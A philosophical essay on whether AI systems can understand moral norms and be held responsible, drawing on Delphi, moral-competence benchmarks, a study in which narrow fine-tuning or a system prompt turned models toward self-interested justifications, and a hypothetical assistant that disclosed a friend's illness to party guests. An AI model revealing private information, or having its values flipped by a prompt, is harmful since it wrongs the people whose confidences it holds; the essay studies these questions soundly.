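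Liwei Jiang and colleagues at the Allen Institute for AI trained Delphi on 1.7 million human judgements from this collection and several others. They put it online in October 2021, and anybody could type in an action and receive a verdict. Delphi handled some changes of context well, rating helping a friend as good but helping a friend spread fake news as bad. Users soon found that they could also get a favourable verdict by adding a pleasant phrase, and one received the verdict that they should commit genocide if that would make everybody happy.

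Critics of Delphi objected that averaging the opinions of crowd workers can't reveal what is right, and that a machine that issues verdicts encourages people to treat it as an authority. Delphi's makers added warnings to the site and retrained the system, and in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025 they described its limits at length as well as its successes. Developers of general assistants mostly taught moral conduct as one part of good conduct instead, through ratings and written principles. The collections of norms are still used for training and testing.

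### What happens when a model learns the rules backwards

Nguyen and colleagues used Social Chemistry 101 to test how much a little further training can change a model's conduct and the reasons it gives. For training, they sampled 2,894 rules about fairness and cheating on which more than 75% of the original annotators had agreed. Another language model expanded each rule into a scenario of about 250 words and wrote an opposite version that recommended breaking the rule. The researchers then lightly trained two copies of each of three fairly small models, LLaMA, Qwen and Pixtral, one on the ordinary rules and the other on the opposites.

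The researchers tested every version on 1,819 situations that had not appeared in training, and two other language models marked the answers. The original LLaMA gave a correct judgement and a matching action 90.3% of the time. The copy trained on the opposite rules did so only 18.9% of the time, and 63.4% of its answers were wrong but internally consistent. The copy trained on the ordinary rules also did worse than the original, at 67.4%. Extra training on the rules evidently doesn't always help, perhaps because narrow training disrupts abilities the model already had.

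The researchers also wrote a hundred dilemmas that closely resemble Ruth's party. In half of them, the model plays a personal assistant that discovers a secret its user is keeping from a partner, such as an addiction, and must choose whether to reveal it. In the others, it plays an administrator that finds a job has gone to somebody's favourite. Two of the researchers read a sample of the models' stated reasons without knowing which version had produced them. The original LLaMA justified 40% of its choices by rules or professional limits and another 40% by principles such as honesty. The copy that had learned the opposite rules gave self-interested reasons in 85% of cases, and often recommended keeping quiet to protect somebody's reputation.

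A system prompt could undo either result. With a prompt to be honest and fair, all three versions of LLaMA justified every choice in the sample by moral principle, and under the opposite prompt even the original model gave self-interested reasons 85% of the time. These figures are imprecise because the sample contained only about twenty answers for each combination of training and prompt, so 85% means seventeen answers. The pattern was less clear in the other models. Qwen still gave moral reasons about 70% of the time after learning the opposite rules, and many of Pixtral's answers made no sense.

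A model trained on self-interested advice can be expected to give self-interested reasons. The opposite scenarios were also more than twice as long as the others and all came from one model, so LLaMA may partly have learned a style of writing. It is more revealing that fewer than 3,000 examples, or a paragraph of instructions, could replace one settled way of justifying conduct with another that was just as fluent. These reasons may not truthfully describe how a model made its choice, and Nguyen and colleagues treat them only as an account that auditors can examine.

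Nguyen and colleagues are also unclear about which choice is the bad one. When they describe the design of the dilemmas, hiding the secret is the safe option and revealing it is the temptation, but when they discuss the results, they treat models that reveal things as well behaved and those that conceal them as misaligned. They note that a model can do harm by following a norm too rigidly, as when an honest system reveals a friend's secret. They set this possibility aside, but it fairly describes what Ruth's assistant did.

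### Testing models' moral competence

Almost any current model will answer that one should keep a friend's secret if the question is asked in the abstract. Julia Haas, Joshua May and colleagues argued in *Nature* in 2026 that such answers show very little. According to UAB Reporter (2026), the news site of May's university, they distinguish moral performance (producing appropriate answers) from moral competence (producing them because of the considerations that matter). May thinks that present systems lack moral competence but future ones might have it. Whether such competence would amount to understanding is a separate question.

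Models are hard to test partly because they have probably been trained on the standard moral dilemmas and commentary on them. Small changes in a question can also alter the answer. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that relabelling two options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" shifted models' choices, and concluded that earlier findings about models' moral judgements could not be upheld. Haas and her colleagues describe models that gave opposite answers to the same question depending on whether it was multiple-choice or asked for a short reply. They recommend changing many details of each story, both those that matter morally and those that don't. For example, it may matter whether a lie to one's wife is part of planning a surprise party, but not whether it is told on a Monday.

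In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) scored answers from models and people on five abilities: identifying morally relevant features, weighing them, giving reasons, reaching a coherent judgement and noticing when information is missing. According to *Language Model Moral Competence*, MINT Lab's overview of research in this area, models generally beat people without training in ethics on standard short stories from published collections, and GPT-4o scored significantly higher on four of the five abilities. When the researchers wrote new stories that buried the relevant facts among irrelevant ones and avoided loaded words such as "betray", several models did significantly worse than people.

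A standard story may thus make the task easier for the model, since its author has already chosen the three or four facts worth mentioning. An assistant searching a mailbox has to find those facts itself. Tom's letter might have contained a recipe, a complaint about trains and two sentences about his illness, with nothing else in the mailbox to mark those two sentences as the ones that mattered. The overview comes from the laboratory where two of the study's authors work, so its praise for the study isn't independent, but the contrast between the two sets of stories is the kind of evidence needed to distinguish recognizing a familiar problem from noticing what matters.

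MINT Lab reports other results that support the same conclusion. In one study, strong models gave the same answer to differently worded versions of a dilemma only 60% to 80% of the time. In another, the values that models endorsed in a questionnaire explained at most 10% of the variation in their judgements about particular cases, compared with 17% to 38% for people. Handoko, Siegel and Lee (2026) describe *MoReBench* as a test of moral reasoning rather than outcomes. For this test, experts wrote more than 23,000 criteria for judging how a model works through a problem. Models met 77.5% of the criteria about avoiding harm but only 41.5% of those about logical reasoning.

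Some of these tests assume there is an agreed right answer to compare the model's answer with. In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar object that this "ground truth" is often disputed. In one study that MINT Lab describes, twenty models faced dilemmas in which both options were defensible, and they chose truth over loyalty about 93% of the time. A model with that leaning might well tell the guests the real reason for the plain food. Many sensible people would call this a mistake in Tom's case, even though they don't think loyalty always comes first.

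People disagree even more across cultures, and models reflect this unevenly. MINT Lab reports that GPT-4 reasoned about as well as graduate students on a standard test in English, Spanish, Russian and Chinese, while two weaker models did no better than chance in Hindi. Another study found that models trained mainly on English text emphasised personal autonomy, while those trained mainly on Chinese text emphasised family and social harmony. The first kind might treat Tom's illness as private, while the second might treat his relatives as having some claim to know. A child would learn the local answer, but an assistant may apply one culture's answer in the other. Haas and her colleagues think different cultures may need separate tests, which people from those cultures would have to help write.

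Most of these scores belong to models that developers had replaced by the autumn of 2026, so they are poor evidence of how often current models fail. Newer models may well do better on all of the tests, but the objections to the tests would still apply, and a higher score on a familiar dilemma would prove as little now as it did in 2023. Popularity also proves little. May says that many ordinary people prefer an AI's moral reasoning to that of a newspaper's ethics columnist, but according to Scientific American, Christian Terwiesch, who has studied such advice, thinks its appeal is hard to separate from how the model delivers it.

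### How this differs from a child's learning

Children and language models learn moral norms in roughly opposite orders. A toddler comforts a crying child before she knows any rule about it, and she gets her first lessons from a few people who look after her. A model is trained on complaints, apologies and arguments from millions of strangers before anyone corrects it. By then it can state the rule about keeping confidences better than most adults can, and correction mainly changes which of its learned ways of responding it uses.

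The people who correct a child also live with her and follow most of the same rules. She can correct them too, as three-year-olds do when a puppet plays a game wrongly. A rater training a chatbot compares two answers to a stranger's question, then goes on to the next pair. In some stages of training, a program or another model gives the score and no person is involved. Chatbots sometimes correct people by refusing requests or pointing out hurtful language, but the raters who shaped that behaviour never find out whether those corrections were fair.

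The model also hasn't wronged the rater. When a girl hits her brother, he cries, and she can see that her parents' anger has something to do with him. A rater who marks down an invitation that mentions chemotherapy is judging a text about an imaginary patient. Children also learn from bystanders, and from gossip about wrongs done to people they have never met. The model has read far more complaints by injured people than any child could hear, but all of them were addressed to someone else. A child who had only overheard blame, and had never been blamed herself, would have missed an important part of her education.

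The largest difference appears after release. Ruth's son may remember for years how upset Tom was. Whether an assistant retains anything from a rebuke depends on where the rebuke is stored. It may stay only in the record of the current task, where it can influence the next few messages before it disappears. The controlling program may save a note, such as "Tom wants his health kept private", and include it in the model's input on later occasions. Or the company may collect the conversation and use it, perhaps months later, to train a new model.

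A saved note is the nearest equivalent to being told off, but it is easily lost. Leibo and colleagues call a memory *consolidated* once an agent has used it so often that its content passes into the weights. The lesson then survives even if someone deletes the memory. Before that point, deletion makes the agent behave as if the event had never occurred. In an ordinary deployed assistant the weights stay fixed, so nothing becomes consolidated, and Ruth can erase the whole episode by clearing the list of saved notes. The note may also be so narrow that it protects Tom but not the next friend who writes in confidence about a divorce.

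Training on collected conversations can produce a lasting change, but it works differently from a child's memory of being blamed. The company decides whether to train on Tom's complaint and, if it does, mixes it with thousands of others. If the complaint has an effect, every copy of the new model will be slightly more discreet, including those used by people who don't know Tom. When a person like Ruth's brother repents, the change is limited to him.

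Leibo and colleagues would like systems to learn continuously from the communities that use them. They suggest that software could detect approval and disapproval in what people write, since a special button would miss nuance. A system could also learn by watching people rebuke each other. But it could learn from the wrong people. In 2016 Microsoft released a chatbot called Tay that learned from its users, and some of them worked together to teach it to write offensive messages. Leibo and colleagues therefore propose that a system check whether someone is a trustworthy guide to a norm, and that developers test anything the system learns before it takes effect.

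## Whether a machine can understand a norm and make it its own

Current models can state the rule about confidences and apply it, somewhat unreliably, to cases they haven't seen. That gives them the first grade of understanding and part of the second. The third premise requires more, because an agent that answers to Tom must see why it was up to him to share the news of his illness, and must be able to keep quiet for that reason. Several philosophers argue that no machine could do either because a machine can only conform to a norm, though they disagree about what it lacks.

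### Moral zombies

Philosophers of mind use the word "zombie" for an imaginary creature that is physically identical to a person and behaves in the same way but has no experiences. Véliz (2021), in *Moral zombies*, imagines such creatures giving to charity, insulting people and betraying them without ever feeling empathy or guilt. She thinks algorithms already resemble them in the limited tasks they share with us. Her argument that neither could be accountable goes roughly like this:

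1. An accountable agent guides its conduct by recognising other people's moral claims.
2. Recognising those claims requires understanding what harm is like for the person who suffers it.
3. Only a being that has felt pleasure and pain can understand this.
4. Algorithms feel nothing.
5. So algorithms are not accountable.

To support the third step, Véliz describes a woman who asks a zombie to stop stepping on her foot because it hurts. The zombie moves, but if it has never felt pain, Véliz doubts that it moved for the reason the woman gave. She thinks an agent needs only a basic acquaintance with pleasure and pain, not experience of every kind, since someone who has never given birth can sympathise with a woman in labour. Without that acquaintance, a machine's values would only be "items on a list", perhaps with numbers for their weights. Véliz also agrees with Hume that beliefs alone cannot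 move anyone to act morally, so she denies machines both the third and the fourth grade of understanding.

She admits that she can't prove the fourth step, but says there is no more reason to think algorithms have feelings than to think rocks do. Semler (2025), in *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, grants that step for the sake of argument and attacks the third. Semler asks what someone who understands why an act is wrong can do, and borrows a list of abilities from the philosopher Alison Hills. Suppose the verdict is that it was wrong to tell the guests, and the explanation is that Tom had asked for secrecy and the news was his to give. Someone who understands why it was wrong can:

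- follow the explanation when somebody else gives it
- give it in her own words
- reach the verdict from the explanation
- reach a similar verdict in a similar case, such as a friend's divorce
- supply the explanation when she has only the verdict
- supply the matching explanation in the similar case.

None of these abilities seems to require feelings. Semler adds that we have a concept of other people's pain as well as of our own. An agent that felt nothing could still know that people try to avoid pain, that causing it is bad, and how it changes what they do. We can likewise see that hurting an octopus is wrong without being able to imagine its pain. And never having been a woman is a poor excuse for a man who claims he can't understand what women face at work.

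Everyone in these examples feels something, however, and Véliz requires only that. Semler concedes this and also accepts that no existing being has moral understanding without consciousness. Semler therefore ends by placing the burden of proof on those who think some minimal experience is necessary, who should explain what it adds to the knowledge that pain is bad.

Véliz could answer that experience shows us *why* pain counts against an act. A man with toothache doesn't need to be told that the pain is bad. A machine that has never felt anything may believe that pain is bad only because everyone says so. It would then be like Levy's anthropologist, who can recite her hosts' reasons without thinking that they count. In *Artificial Moral Agency*, Gudmunsen (2023) makes the related argument that a machine could respond to moral reasons and still not be responsible, because it relied on moral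 deference, which means taking moral conclusions from somebody else.

This answer works better for some norms than for others. Even if Tom never learned about the message and the guests treated him kindly, he would still have a complaint, because somebody else had made a decision that was his to make. To understand this, an agent needs to know what a request is and why people want to choose who knows about their lives. It is hard to see why it also needs to have had a headache. Véliz might reply that such choices matter only to beings whose lives can go well or badly. That may be true, but it doesn't follow that an agent must be such a being to understand why the choice matters to Tom. Her argument is therefore stronger for the rule against hitting than for the rule about secrets.

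*Artificial agency, consciousness, and the criteria for moral agency* makes another argument from consciousness, one that does not depend on understanding. It claims that it is irrational to praise or censure anything that cannot have conscious states like pride and shame. If that is right, it could be irrational to blame a machine even if it had all the abilities Hills describes.

### Acting for the right reasons

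Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser argued in 2015 that autonomous weapons could never act for the right reasons. They compared such a weapon to a racist soldier who fights in a just war because he wants to kill people of the enemy's race. We would object to sending him, even if he never broke the rules of war. A machine doesn't hate anyone, but it too would kill without acting on the reasons that justify the killing.

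Purves and his colleagues considered two accounts of acting for a reason. On one, a belief and a desire must cause the act in the right way. On the other, the agent must take some consideration to count in favour of the act. They held that a machine has no such attitudes, so it can't act for a reason on either account. But they thought autonomous weapons might still be worth using if they made far fewer mistakes than soldiers.

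Training from ratings makes this worry concrete, since a model may learn to be brief rather than discreet if its raters preferred discreet invitations only because they were shorter. It would then keep Tom's secret much as the racist soldier keeps the rules of war. We could test for this by varying the details, as Haas and her colleagues recommend, for example by making the indiscreet message the shorter one or having Tom write that he wants everybody to know. If the assistant's conduct followed Tom's wishes through enough such changes, brevity would no longer explain it. Semler calls the ability to adjust in this way regulative control, and gives the example of a person who is dividing money between two people and would divide it differently if she learned that one had stolen from the other.

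A defender of the right-reasons argument may say that even such an assistant would have no beliefs or desires. Semler replies that neither requires feeling. Kaitlyn takes her passport to Zurich because she believes that Switzerland is a country, but having this belief doesn't feel like anything to her. If a belief is a state that stores information and helps to guide conduct, and a desire is a state that directs conduct towards a goal, a machine could have both. It could then help a stranger because it believed that helping was right and wanted to do what was right. Some philosophers think belief and desire involve more than this, but their objection is to machines having minds at all and has no special connection with morality.

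Purves and his colleagues also argued that nobody could program moral judgement, because no set of rules captures it. Véliz agrees, and gives the example of a rule against making people cry, which would need an exception for vaccinating children and then others without end. Semler answers that this is a problem with only one way of programming. Language models support this reply, since they learn most of their norms from examples rather than a list of rules.

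Véliz also wrote that nobody can persuade an algorithm with good reasons, and that one can only program it differently. Users can now often get an assistant to change a plan by explaining the plan's flaws. The assistant may treat the explanation as just another instruction, but we can no longer infer this from an inability to respond to arguments.

### Landmines and intentions

Deborah Johnson, in *Computer systems* (2006), argues that computers have moral importance but are not moral agents. She takes five conditions for action from standard theories:

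1. The agent has beliefs, desires and an intention to act.
2. The agent does something outwardly.
3. The inner state causes the outward behaviour.
4. The behaviour has an effect.
5. The effect is on someone whom it can help or harm.

Johnson accepts that computers can meet all but the first condition. Ruth's assistant sent a message because of what was happening inside it, thirty people read the message, and Tom was worse off. But Johnson thinks computers have no mental states, and that even if they did, they would have no intentions that came from freedom. She imagines two men, John and Jack, who have the same beliefs and desires about a woman called Mary. John shoots her and Jack doesn't. Only John forms the intention to act, and Johnson attributes the difference to their freedom, which she admits is "somewhat mysterious".

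She describes computers instead as components of human action. Suppose a landmine kills a child years after a war. It explodes on its own, but its designer made it respond to any sufficient pressure, and soldiers chose where to put it. The designer, the device and the user all contribute to the child's death. Johnson says the same of a program that breaks into computers and learns more efficient ways to do it. The program learns in the way its designer built it to learn, and people who release something they can't predict are taking a risk.

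This account explains well why the humans are responsible, since the company built Ruth's assistant and Ruth gave it her mail. But their contribution doesn't show that the assistant has no responsibility of its own. An army trained the soldiers who laid the mine, and a government sent them, yet the soldiers may share the blame. On Johnson's view, the soldiers differ from the mine because they are free. But she also says we can't know whether a computer's unpredictability is like human freedom in the way that matters. That is a reason to doubt that computers can be moral agents on their own, but she concludes that they never can be. Some theories of accountability, such as Strawson's, also don't require choices that earlier causes don't determine.

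Floridi and Sanders (2004), in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, reject the condition that Johnson thinks computers fail. They propose a "mind-less morality" in which a moral agent needs neither mental states nor free will. They say an agent responds to stimuli (interactivity), can change its state without a stimulus (autonomy) and can change the rules by which its state changes (adaptability). Whether something has these properties depends on the level at which we describe it. For example, an assistant that saves notes about its users seems to change its own rules if we look only at the messages going in and out, but if we look at the underlying program, the notes may just be more input to a process that stays the same.

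An agent is good if all its actions respect a chosen threshold, and evil if any of them violates it. For example, let *n*(*a*) be the number of private facts that an action *a* reveals without permission, and set the threshold at zero:

good: *n*(*a*) = 0 for every action *a*

evil: *n*(*a*) > 0 for at least one action *a*

By this measure Ruth's assistant is evil, although it worded the message kindly. The measure may help identify systems that need correcting, but it doesn't address whether a machine can understand a norm. Floridi and Sanders acknowledge that their moral agents may lack responsibility. According to Véliz, they call an agent "accountable" for some good or evil if the agent is its source, which is close to saying that the agent caused it. An agent can respect a threshold without knowing that there is a rule, so their account doesn't show that a machine could have even the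 first grade of understanding.

### What corporations show

The example of corporations is a better reply to Johnson. A company has no brain and presumably feels nothing, but people say that it knew about a danger, decided to ignore it and ought to apologise. Christian List, in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (2021), tentatively argues that if companies can be responsible moral agents, suitably built machines could be too, since both are non-human agents that pursue goals. To be responsible, in his view, they must be able to make judgements about right and wrong and act on them, and they must have the relevant information and control over what they do.

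A group's judgement can differ from what most of its members think, as List and Philip Pettit have shown with cases like this one. A hospital committee has to keep a patient's illness secret if he asked for secrecy and nobody else is at risk, and otherwise has to disclose it. Its three members disagree:

| | Did he ask for secrecy? | Is everyone else safe? | Should we keep the secret? |
|---|---|---|---|
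| First member | yes | yes | yes |
| Second member | yes | no | no |
| Third member | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

If the committee votes on the first two questions and then applies its rule, it will keep the secret, even though two of its three members think it shouldn't. We can explain the decision by the committee's procedure, but not by saying that most members wanted it.

Courtenage (2023), in *Intelligent machines, collectives, and moral responsibility*, describes how a company that dumps chemical waste in a river can meet the usual conditions for responsibility. It has procedures for choosing between options, plans that represent its goals, and policies that define what counts as harm. An intelligent machine seems similar, because people also create it for a purpose and leave it to find the best way to achieve that purpose. But Courtenage thinks companies can be responsible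 only because they have human members.

A company's members matter to what it understands as well as to what it chooses. If its policy on waste is indefensible, an employee can notice this and object, and others can see her point. The company's understanding of why pollution is wrong may just be its employees' understanding. The comparison shows that an agent can have goals and reach decisions without a brain of its own, which answers part of Johnson's objection, but it doesn't show that an agent could understand a moral reason if nobody inside it did.

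### Judging by appearances

Perhaps we should not ask what goes on inside a machine, since we rarely ask this about people. Nobody checks whether a neighbour has free will before blaming him for playing loud music. Coeckelbergh (2009), in *Virtual moral agency, virtual moral responsibility*, argues that we hold each other responsible based on how we appear to each other. Even a court has to infer what a defendant was thinking from outward evidence. Coeckelbergh calls agency and responsibility ascribed on this basis "virtual". He thinks we are justified in ascribing them to machines to the extent that they seem like us, though some judgements about appearances are more adequate than others.

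John Danaher defends a related view, which he calls ethical behaviourism, in *Welcoming Robots into the Moral Circle* (2020). If a robot consistently behaves like a being we agree has moral status, he argues, we should give the robot the same status. Danaher accepts that moral status may ultimately depend on something inner, like the capacity to suffer, but thinks behaviour is sufficient evidence for it. He was writing about moral patients, but someone could similarly argue that if a machine responded to reasons and complaints just as accountable people do, we would have to treat it as accountable too.

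Gudmunsen makes a similar point against arguments like Véliz's. People can competently judge whether a non-human is a moral agent without knowing whether it is conscious, so consciousness can't be a condition of moral agency. But something can be necessary even if people don't check for it. Doctors could recognise cholera by its symptoms before anyone knew about the bacterium that causes it, even though no one can have cholera without the bacterium.

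How much an appearance proves also depends on what produced it. When the neighbour says he is sorry, we take it as a sign of remorse partly because he is the same kind of creature as us and learned to apologise by upsetting people. A language model learned from a huge number of written apologies, and its developers may have rewarded it for sounding considerate. We would expect it to apologise well whether or not it understood what it had done, so its apology is weaker evidence than his. People can mislead us too, as charming psychopaths do, and when we suspect this we look for other evidence.

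Coeckelbergh says that virtual responsibility should lead at most to virtual blame. But if Tom really blamed the assistant, his anger would be real. The argument from appearances may justify people in treating a machine *as if* it were accountable, because they have nothing better to go on, but it leaves open whether they would be right.

### Giving and asking for reasons

The American philosopher Robert Brandom offers a different reason for not looking inside the agent. In *Making It Explicit* (1994) he explains the meaning of words by their role in a social practice, the game of giving and asking for reasons. A parrot might learn to squawk "red" at red things as reliably as a person. But it wouldn't know that red things are coloured, or that something red all over can't be green. Someone who *says* that a thing is red undertakes a commitment, so others can hold her to what follows from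 it and ask for her reasons. She is entitled to the commitment if she can defend it when necessary. The people she talks to keep track of her commitments and entitlements, which Brandom calls scorekeeping.

Suppose Ruth protects Tom's secret by telling a guest that Tom is on holiday. She can't then mention that she saw him this morning. If the guest has just met Tom at the chemist's, the guest can challenge her, and if she has no answer, the guest will be slower to believe her next time. When Ruth promised Tom to tell nobody, she committed herself to acting in a certain way, and he was entitled to complain if she didn't.

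*Asymmetric Communication* (Fenoglio, 2026) applies this account to language models. Fenoglio argues that in any exchange between a person and a model, only the person enforces standards of correctness, only humans are accountable, and what the model's output counts as depends entirely on what people do with it. The output can be useful and people can assess it, but the model makes no commitments of its own. On this view, a model that invents a fact has produced a fluent sentence without being entitled to it, rather than made an error of reasoning.

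Fenoglio thinks this would be true of any model, however capable. He discusses research in which models predicted some of their own behaviour, and a model could sometimes report a concept that a researcher had inserted into its internal workings. These findings may show that a model's reports depend on its internal states. But he says a report is a commitment only when others can challenge the speaker, sanction her and withdraw her entitlements, and she bears the consequences. His criterion is "positional" because it concerns a place in a practice rather than an ability, so no test of behaviour could show that a model met it.

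This fits much of what happened at Ruth's party. A guest who doubted the message that Tom was having chemotherapy would have asked Ruth. If the assistant had promised Tom to be discreet, its promise would have been worth little unless Ruth or the company backed it.

But Fenoglio's account describes the position that people now give machines, and they may be wrong to withhold a better one. Athenian courts did not let slaves testify as free men did, and this was unjust partly because slaves could give and assess reasons. Abilities therefore matter to whether an exclusion is just. Fenoglio also leaves open whether future institutions could give artificial systems that better position. This is hard to reconcile with his claim that the asymmetry follows from what it takes to participate in a language game at all, because an asymmetry that institutions could remove would depend on our present arrangements.

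An assistant can also keep score, since it can already point out that two of Ruth's instructions contradict each other. Fenoglio would presumably say that this counts as a correction only if Ruth accepts it, but her brother can ignore her corrections too. The clearer difference between the assistant and her brother is that he loses something when she stops trusting him.

### Whose values are they?

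Suppose a future assistant overcame all these objections. It would see why Tom's request mattered, keep quiet for that reason, and have a recognised place among people who give and ask for reasons. Somebody could still object that its values were really the company's.

Alfred Mele illustrates this objection with two invented cases. Ann is a philosopher who has chosen over many years to put her work first. Her colleague Beth is just as gifted but cares more about other things, so their dean has brainwashers secretly give Beth values like Ann's overnight. The two women then work equally hard and give the same reasons for it. Mele thinks Ann is living by her own values and Beth is not, because the brainwashers bypassed Beth's ability to assess and revise what she cared about, and she can't simply shed the new values.

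Raul Hakli and Pekka Mäkelä apply Mele's view to machines in *Moral Responsibility of Robots and Hybrid Agents* (2019). They argue that even a robot with every ability that moral agency requires would not be responsible, because its history would deprive it of autonomy. Its programmers gave it its values, much as the brainwashers gave Beth hers. Courtenage likewise compares designing a machine to manipulating a person covertly, but he allows that a weak and abstract enough design might leave a machine enough freedom to be responsible.

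The comparison with Beth isn't quite fair to the machine, because the brainwashers overrode values she already had, while a newly built machine has none to override. Mele's story about Ernie is closer. In a world where earlier causes fix everything, a goddess assembles a fertilised egg so that it will become a man who performs a particular act thirty years later. Ernie grows up, deliberates as well as anybody, and performs it. Some people think he can't be responsible, because the goddess planned his act. Others reply that he has the same abilities as a man whose egg came about by chance, so if one is responsible, both are. If they are right, being designed on purpose doesn't excuse an agent.

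Parents also try to give their children particular values. Hardly anyone thinks that a woman's honesty belongs to her mother because her mother worked hard to instil it. The three cases differ in how the values arrive and what the agent can do about them later:

| | Beth | A child | An assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier values | her own, which the brainwashers override | none to begin with | none to begin with |
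| How the new values arrive | all at once, bypassing her judgement | over years, and increasingly through her own judgement | in training, as developers adjust the weights |
| Power to revise them | little or none | grows as she does | little after release, though the company can retrain it |

A two-year-old can't assess what her parents teach her, so she acquires her first values without judging them, just as an AI assistant does. By fifteen she argues with her parents, keeping some of what they taught her and dropping the rest. Fischer and Ravizza think that growing up also involves taking responsibility. A child comes to see herself as the source of what she does and as a fair target for other people's reactions, partly because of how her parents react when she hurts somebody. If so, blame teaches her both the rule and that her conduct is her own. A model can easily produce the sentence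 "I am responsible for that message", but on this view it takes responsibility only if the sentence expresses a belief it formed from evidence about its own choices.

Harry Frankfurt thought that a motive is a person's own if she now fully identifies with it, however she came to have it, even if a manipulator put it there. On this view, a machine could also own its values if it endorsed them. But the company that trains it can produce the endorsement along with the values, and a short prompt can sometimes reverse both, as it did in the models that Nguyen and colleagues tested.

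Gudmunsen's thesis is that designed systems generally can't be responsible because they are not autonomous, though some kinds of design might avoid the problem. Gudmunsen thinks the most promising way to make an artificial moral agent is to let one evolve among artificial organisms. No designer would then have chosen the agent's values, but the agent wouldn't necessarily have any more say in them, since evolution gave people motives they didn't choose either.

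What an agent can do with its values therefore seems to matter more than where they came from. A machine that could question what it had learned, reject some of it for good reasons and stand by the rest under pressure would be in much the same position as the fifteen-year-old. None of these arguments shows that such a machine is impossible to build. But a company has a strong reason not to sell one, because an assistant that resists correction is dangerous whenever its judgement is bad.

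Ruth's assistant is different. If she complained, it could probably explain well why the news was Tom's to give, and apply the same reasoning to a friend's divorce. But if the company then retrained it to value prompt replies above privacy, it might defend the original message just as well. Tom would expect an explanation if Ruth's brother changed his mind that suddenly.

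## Whether blame and punishment can do their work on a machine

Suppose Tom finds out about the message and writes to the assistant, "I asked Ruth to keep this private, and you told thirty people." He may be demanding that it recognise what it did to him, wanting it to suffer, or just trying to stop it doing the same to somebody else. If he sends these words to Ruth's brother, he can pursue all three aims at once and has no reason to separate them. He needs to separate them with a machine because it might be a suitable target for one aim but not for the others.

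### Making a demand

Gary Watson suggested in "Responsibility and the Limits of Evil" (1987) that resentment is the beginning of a message to the person who provoked it. Philosophers use the term *moral address* for blame that makes a demand and expects the blamed person to respond to it. There is little point in making a demand of someone who can't understand it, which helps explain why Strawson exempted small children from resentment.

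Watson noticed that this explanation might also excuse some very bad people. He discussed Robert Harris, who murdered two teenage boys in California in 1978 and seemed to care nothing for them. If Harris had become so indifferent to others that no moral demand could reach him, his extreme evil would exempt him from blame. A machine presents almost the reverse problem. An assistant receives every complaint politely, so Tom can't tell from its manner whether his demand has reached anything that could accept or reject it.

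Stephen Darwall's *The Second-Person Standpoint* (2006) explains what accepting a demand involves. If someone is standing on your foot, you can tell him that you are in pain and hope he thinks pain is bad, which would give anyone able to move him a reason to do so. If you instead tell him to get off, you claim the authority to demand this of him in particular, and you assume he can recognise that authority and hold himself to the demand. If he moves only because you are bigger than he is, he hasn't accepted that you have that authority.

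Ruth's assistant may have trouble recognising Tom's authority because developers try to train assistants to treat incoming mail as information, not instructions. Otherwise, any stranger could take control of an assistant by writing to it. So the assistant may follow Ruth's wishes and treat Tom's complaint as a fact about Tom. This is sensible security, but Tom's claim to his own secret doesn't depend on Ruth's backing. An assistant that recognised the claim would refuse to pass his letter round even if Ruth asked it to.

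Michael McKenna compares holding someone responsible to a conversation. In *Conversation and Responsibility* (2012), he argues that acts have "agent meaning", which depends on the moral quality of the will behind them, much as a remark has the meaning its speaker gives it. When Ruth's brother told the guests, his act meant something like "your privacy matters less than my evening". Tom's anger is a reply to that, and the brother can respond by defending himself or apologising. If the assistant has no will that could be good or bad, its message meant only that dinner was early and Tom was having chemotherapy, so Tom's anger would be a reply to an insult that nobody had made.

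Philosophers disagree about how much the recipient of blame has to do. Gogoshin quotes Coleen Macnamara's view that taking up blame amounts to feeling guilt and expressing it by making amends. On this view, something that feels nothing can't take up blame, however well it understands the complaint. That may be too strict. Someone numb with depression can admit that she betrayed a friend, see why it was wrong and spend weeks putting it right without feeling guilty, and it would be harsh to say that she hadn't taken up the blame. But she felt guilt before her depression, so her case doesn't show that an agent that has never felt it could take up blame.

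People often express blame by complaining about the culprit to each other, so much of it never reaches him. Tom could complain about the assistant to his friends, who might then keep it out of their own mail. But a bad review of a kettle warns people in the same way, without being addressed to the kettle.

### Does the recipient need an inner life?

Strawson's account becomes a stricter test if, as Pamela Hieronymi reads him, he assumed that the people he described have the abilities that members of the actual moral community ordinarily have. A machine would then have to meet two conditions. People would have to be disposed to resent it, thank it and so on, and it would have to actually be able to feel such attitudes itself, understand them as demands, and respond to them. If a man seriously resents his coffee table, the table meets only the first condition. The same would be true of a machine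 that imitated a person perfectly but had nothing going on inside, because it would have no will and so couldn't show ill will.

One objection to this test is that machines may soon take part in most decisions, which would change what counts as ordinary. A defender can reply that if most of the population were under five, adults still wouldn't treat toddlers as full members of the moral community. That seems right, but it suggests that being ordinary isn't what matters, since toddlers would be ordinary in that world and we would still exempt them because of what they couldn't do.

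The verdict on the perfect imitator also follows too easily, since the machine is defined as having no will. A harder case is a machine that has stable goals and gives weight to other people's claims but feels nothing. Excluding it means arguing that resentment and regard require feeling, which is the same dispute as the one between Véliz and Semler.

It is also hard to tell which kind of machine we are dealing with. A cautious observer could borrow a rule from research on octopuses, and credit an animal with a human-like ability only if nothing else explains its behaviour. This would protect us from being fooled, but with a language model, imitation will nearly always be another possible explanation, even if the model has really acquired the ability.

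Antill (2024), in *Robots and reactive attitudes*, denies that a machine has to be conscious to be a fitting object of reactive attitudes. He uses the example of love to argue that a sophisticated machine without consciousness might deserve moral concern. The example gives little support for blaming machines, since people love newborn babies but would be foolish to resent them, and Strawson himself thought that some kinds of love are compatible with the objective attitude. Ho, in *Moral Difference between Humans and Robots*, draws on Strawson to argue that a robot would still differ from us morally even if it behaved as well as we do.

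Tom is still angry. If the culprit is Ruth's brother, Tom can find out whether he meant any harm, and Tom's anger will grow or fade accordingly. *Reactive Attitudes and AI-Agents* (2024) argues that AI agents can disrupt this way of regulating such feelings. Victims may then suffer a second, "hermeneutic" harm because they can't make sense of what happened to them. Tom might read the assistant's explanation several times and still not know whether there was any attitude behind the message for him to resent.

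### Punishment and suffering

Robert Sparrow argued in "Killer Robots" (2007) that nobody can punish a machine. He imagined an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs enemy soldiers who have surrendered, and asked who could be responsible for the crime. He ruled out the aircraft because, in his view, we can hold someone responsible only if we could punish them, and punishment has to make them suffer. An air force could dismantle or reprogram the aircraft, but neither would be a punishment because the aircraft couldn't suffer.

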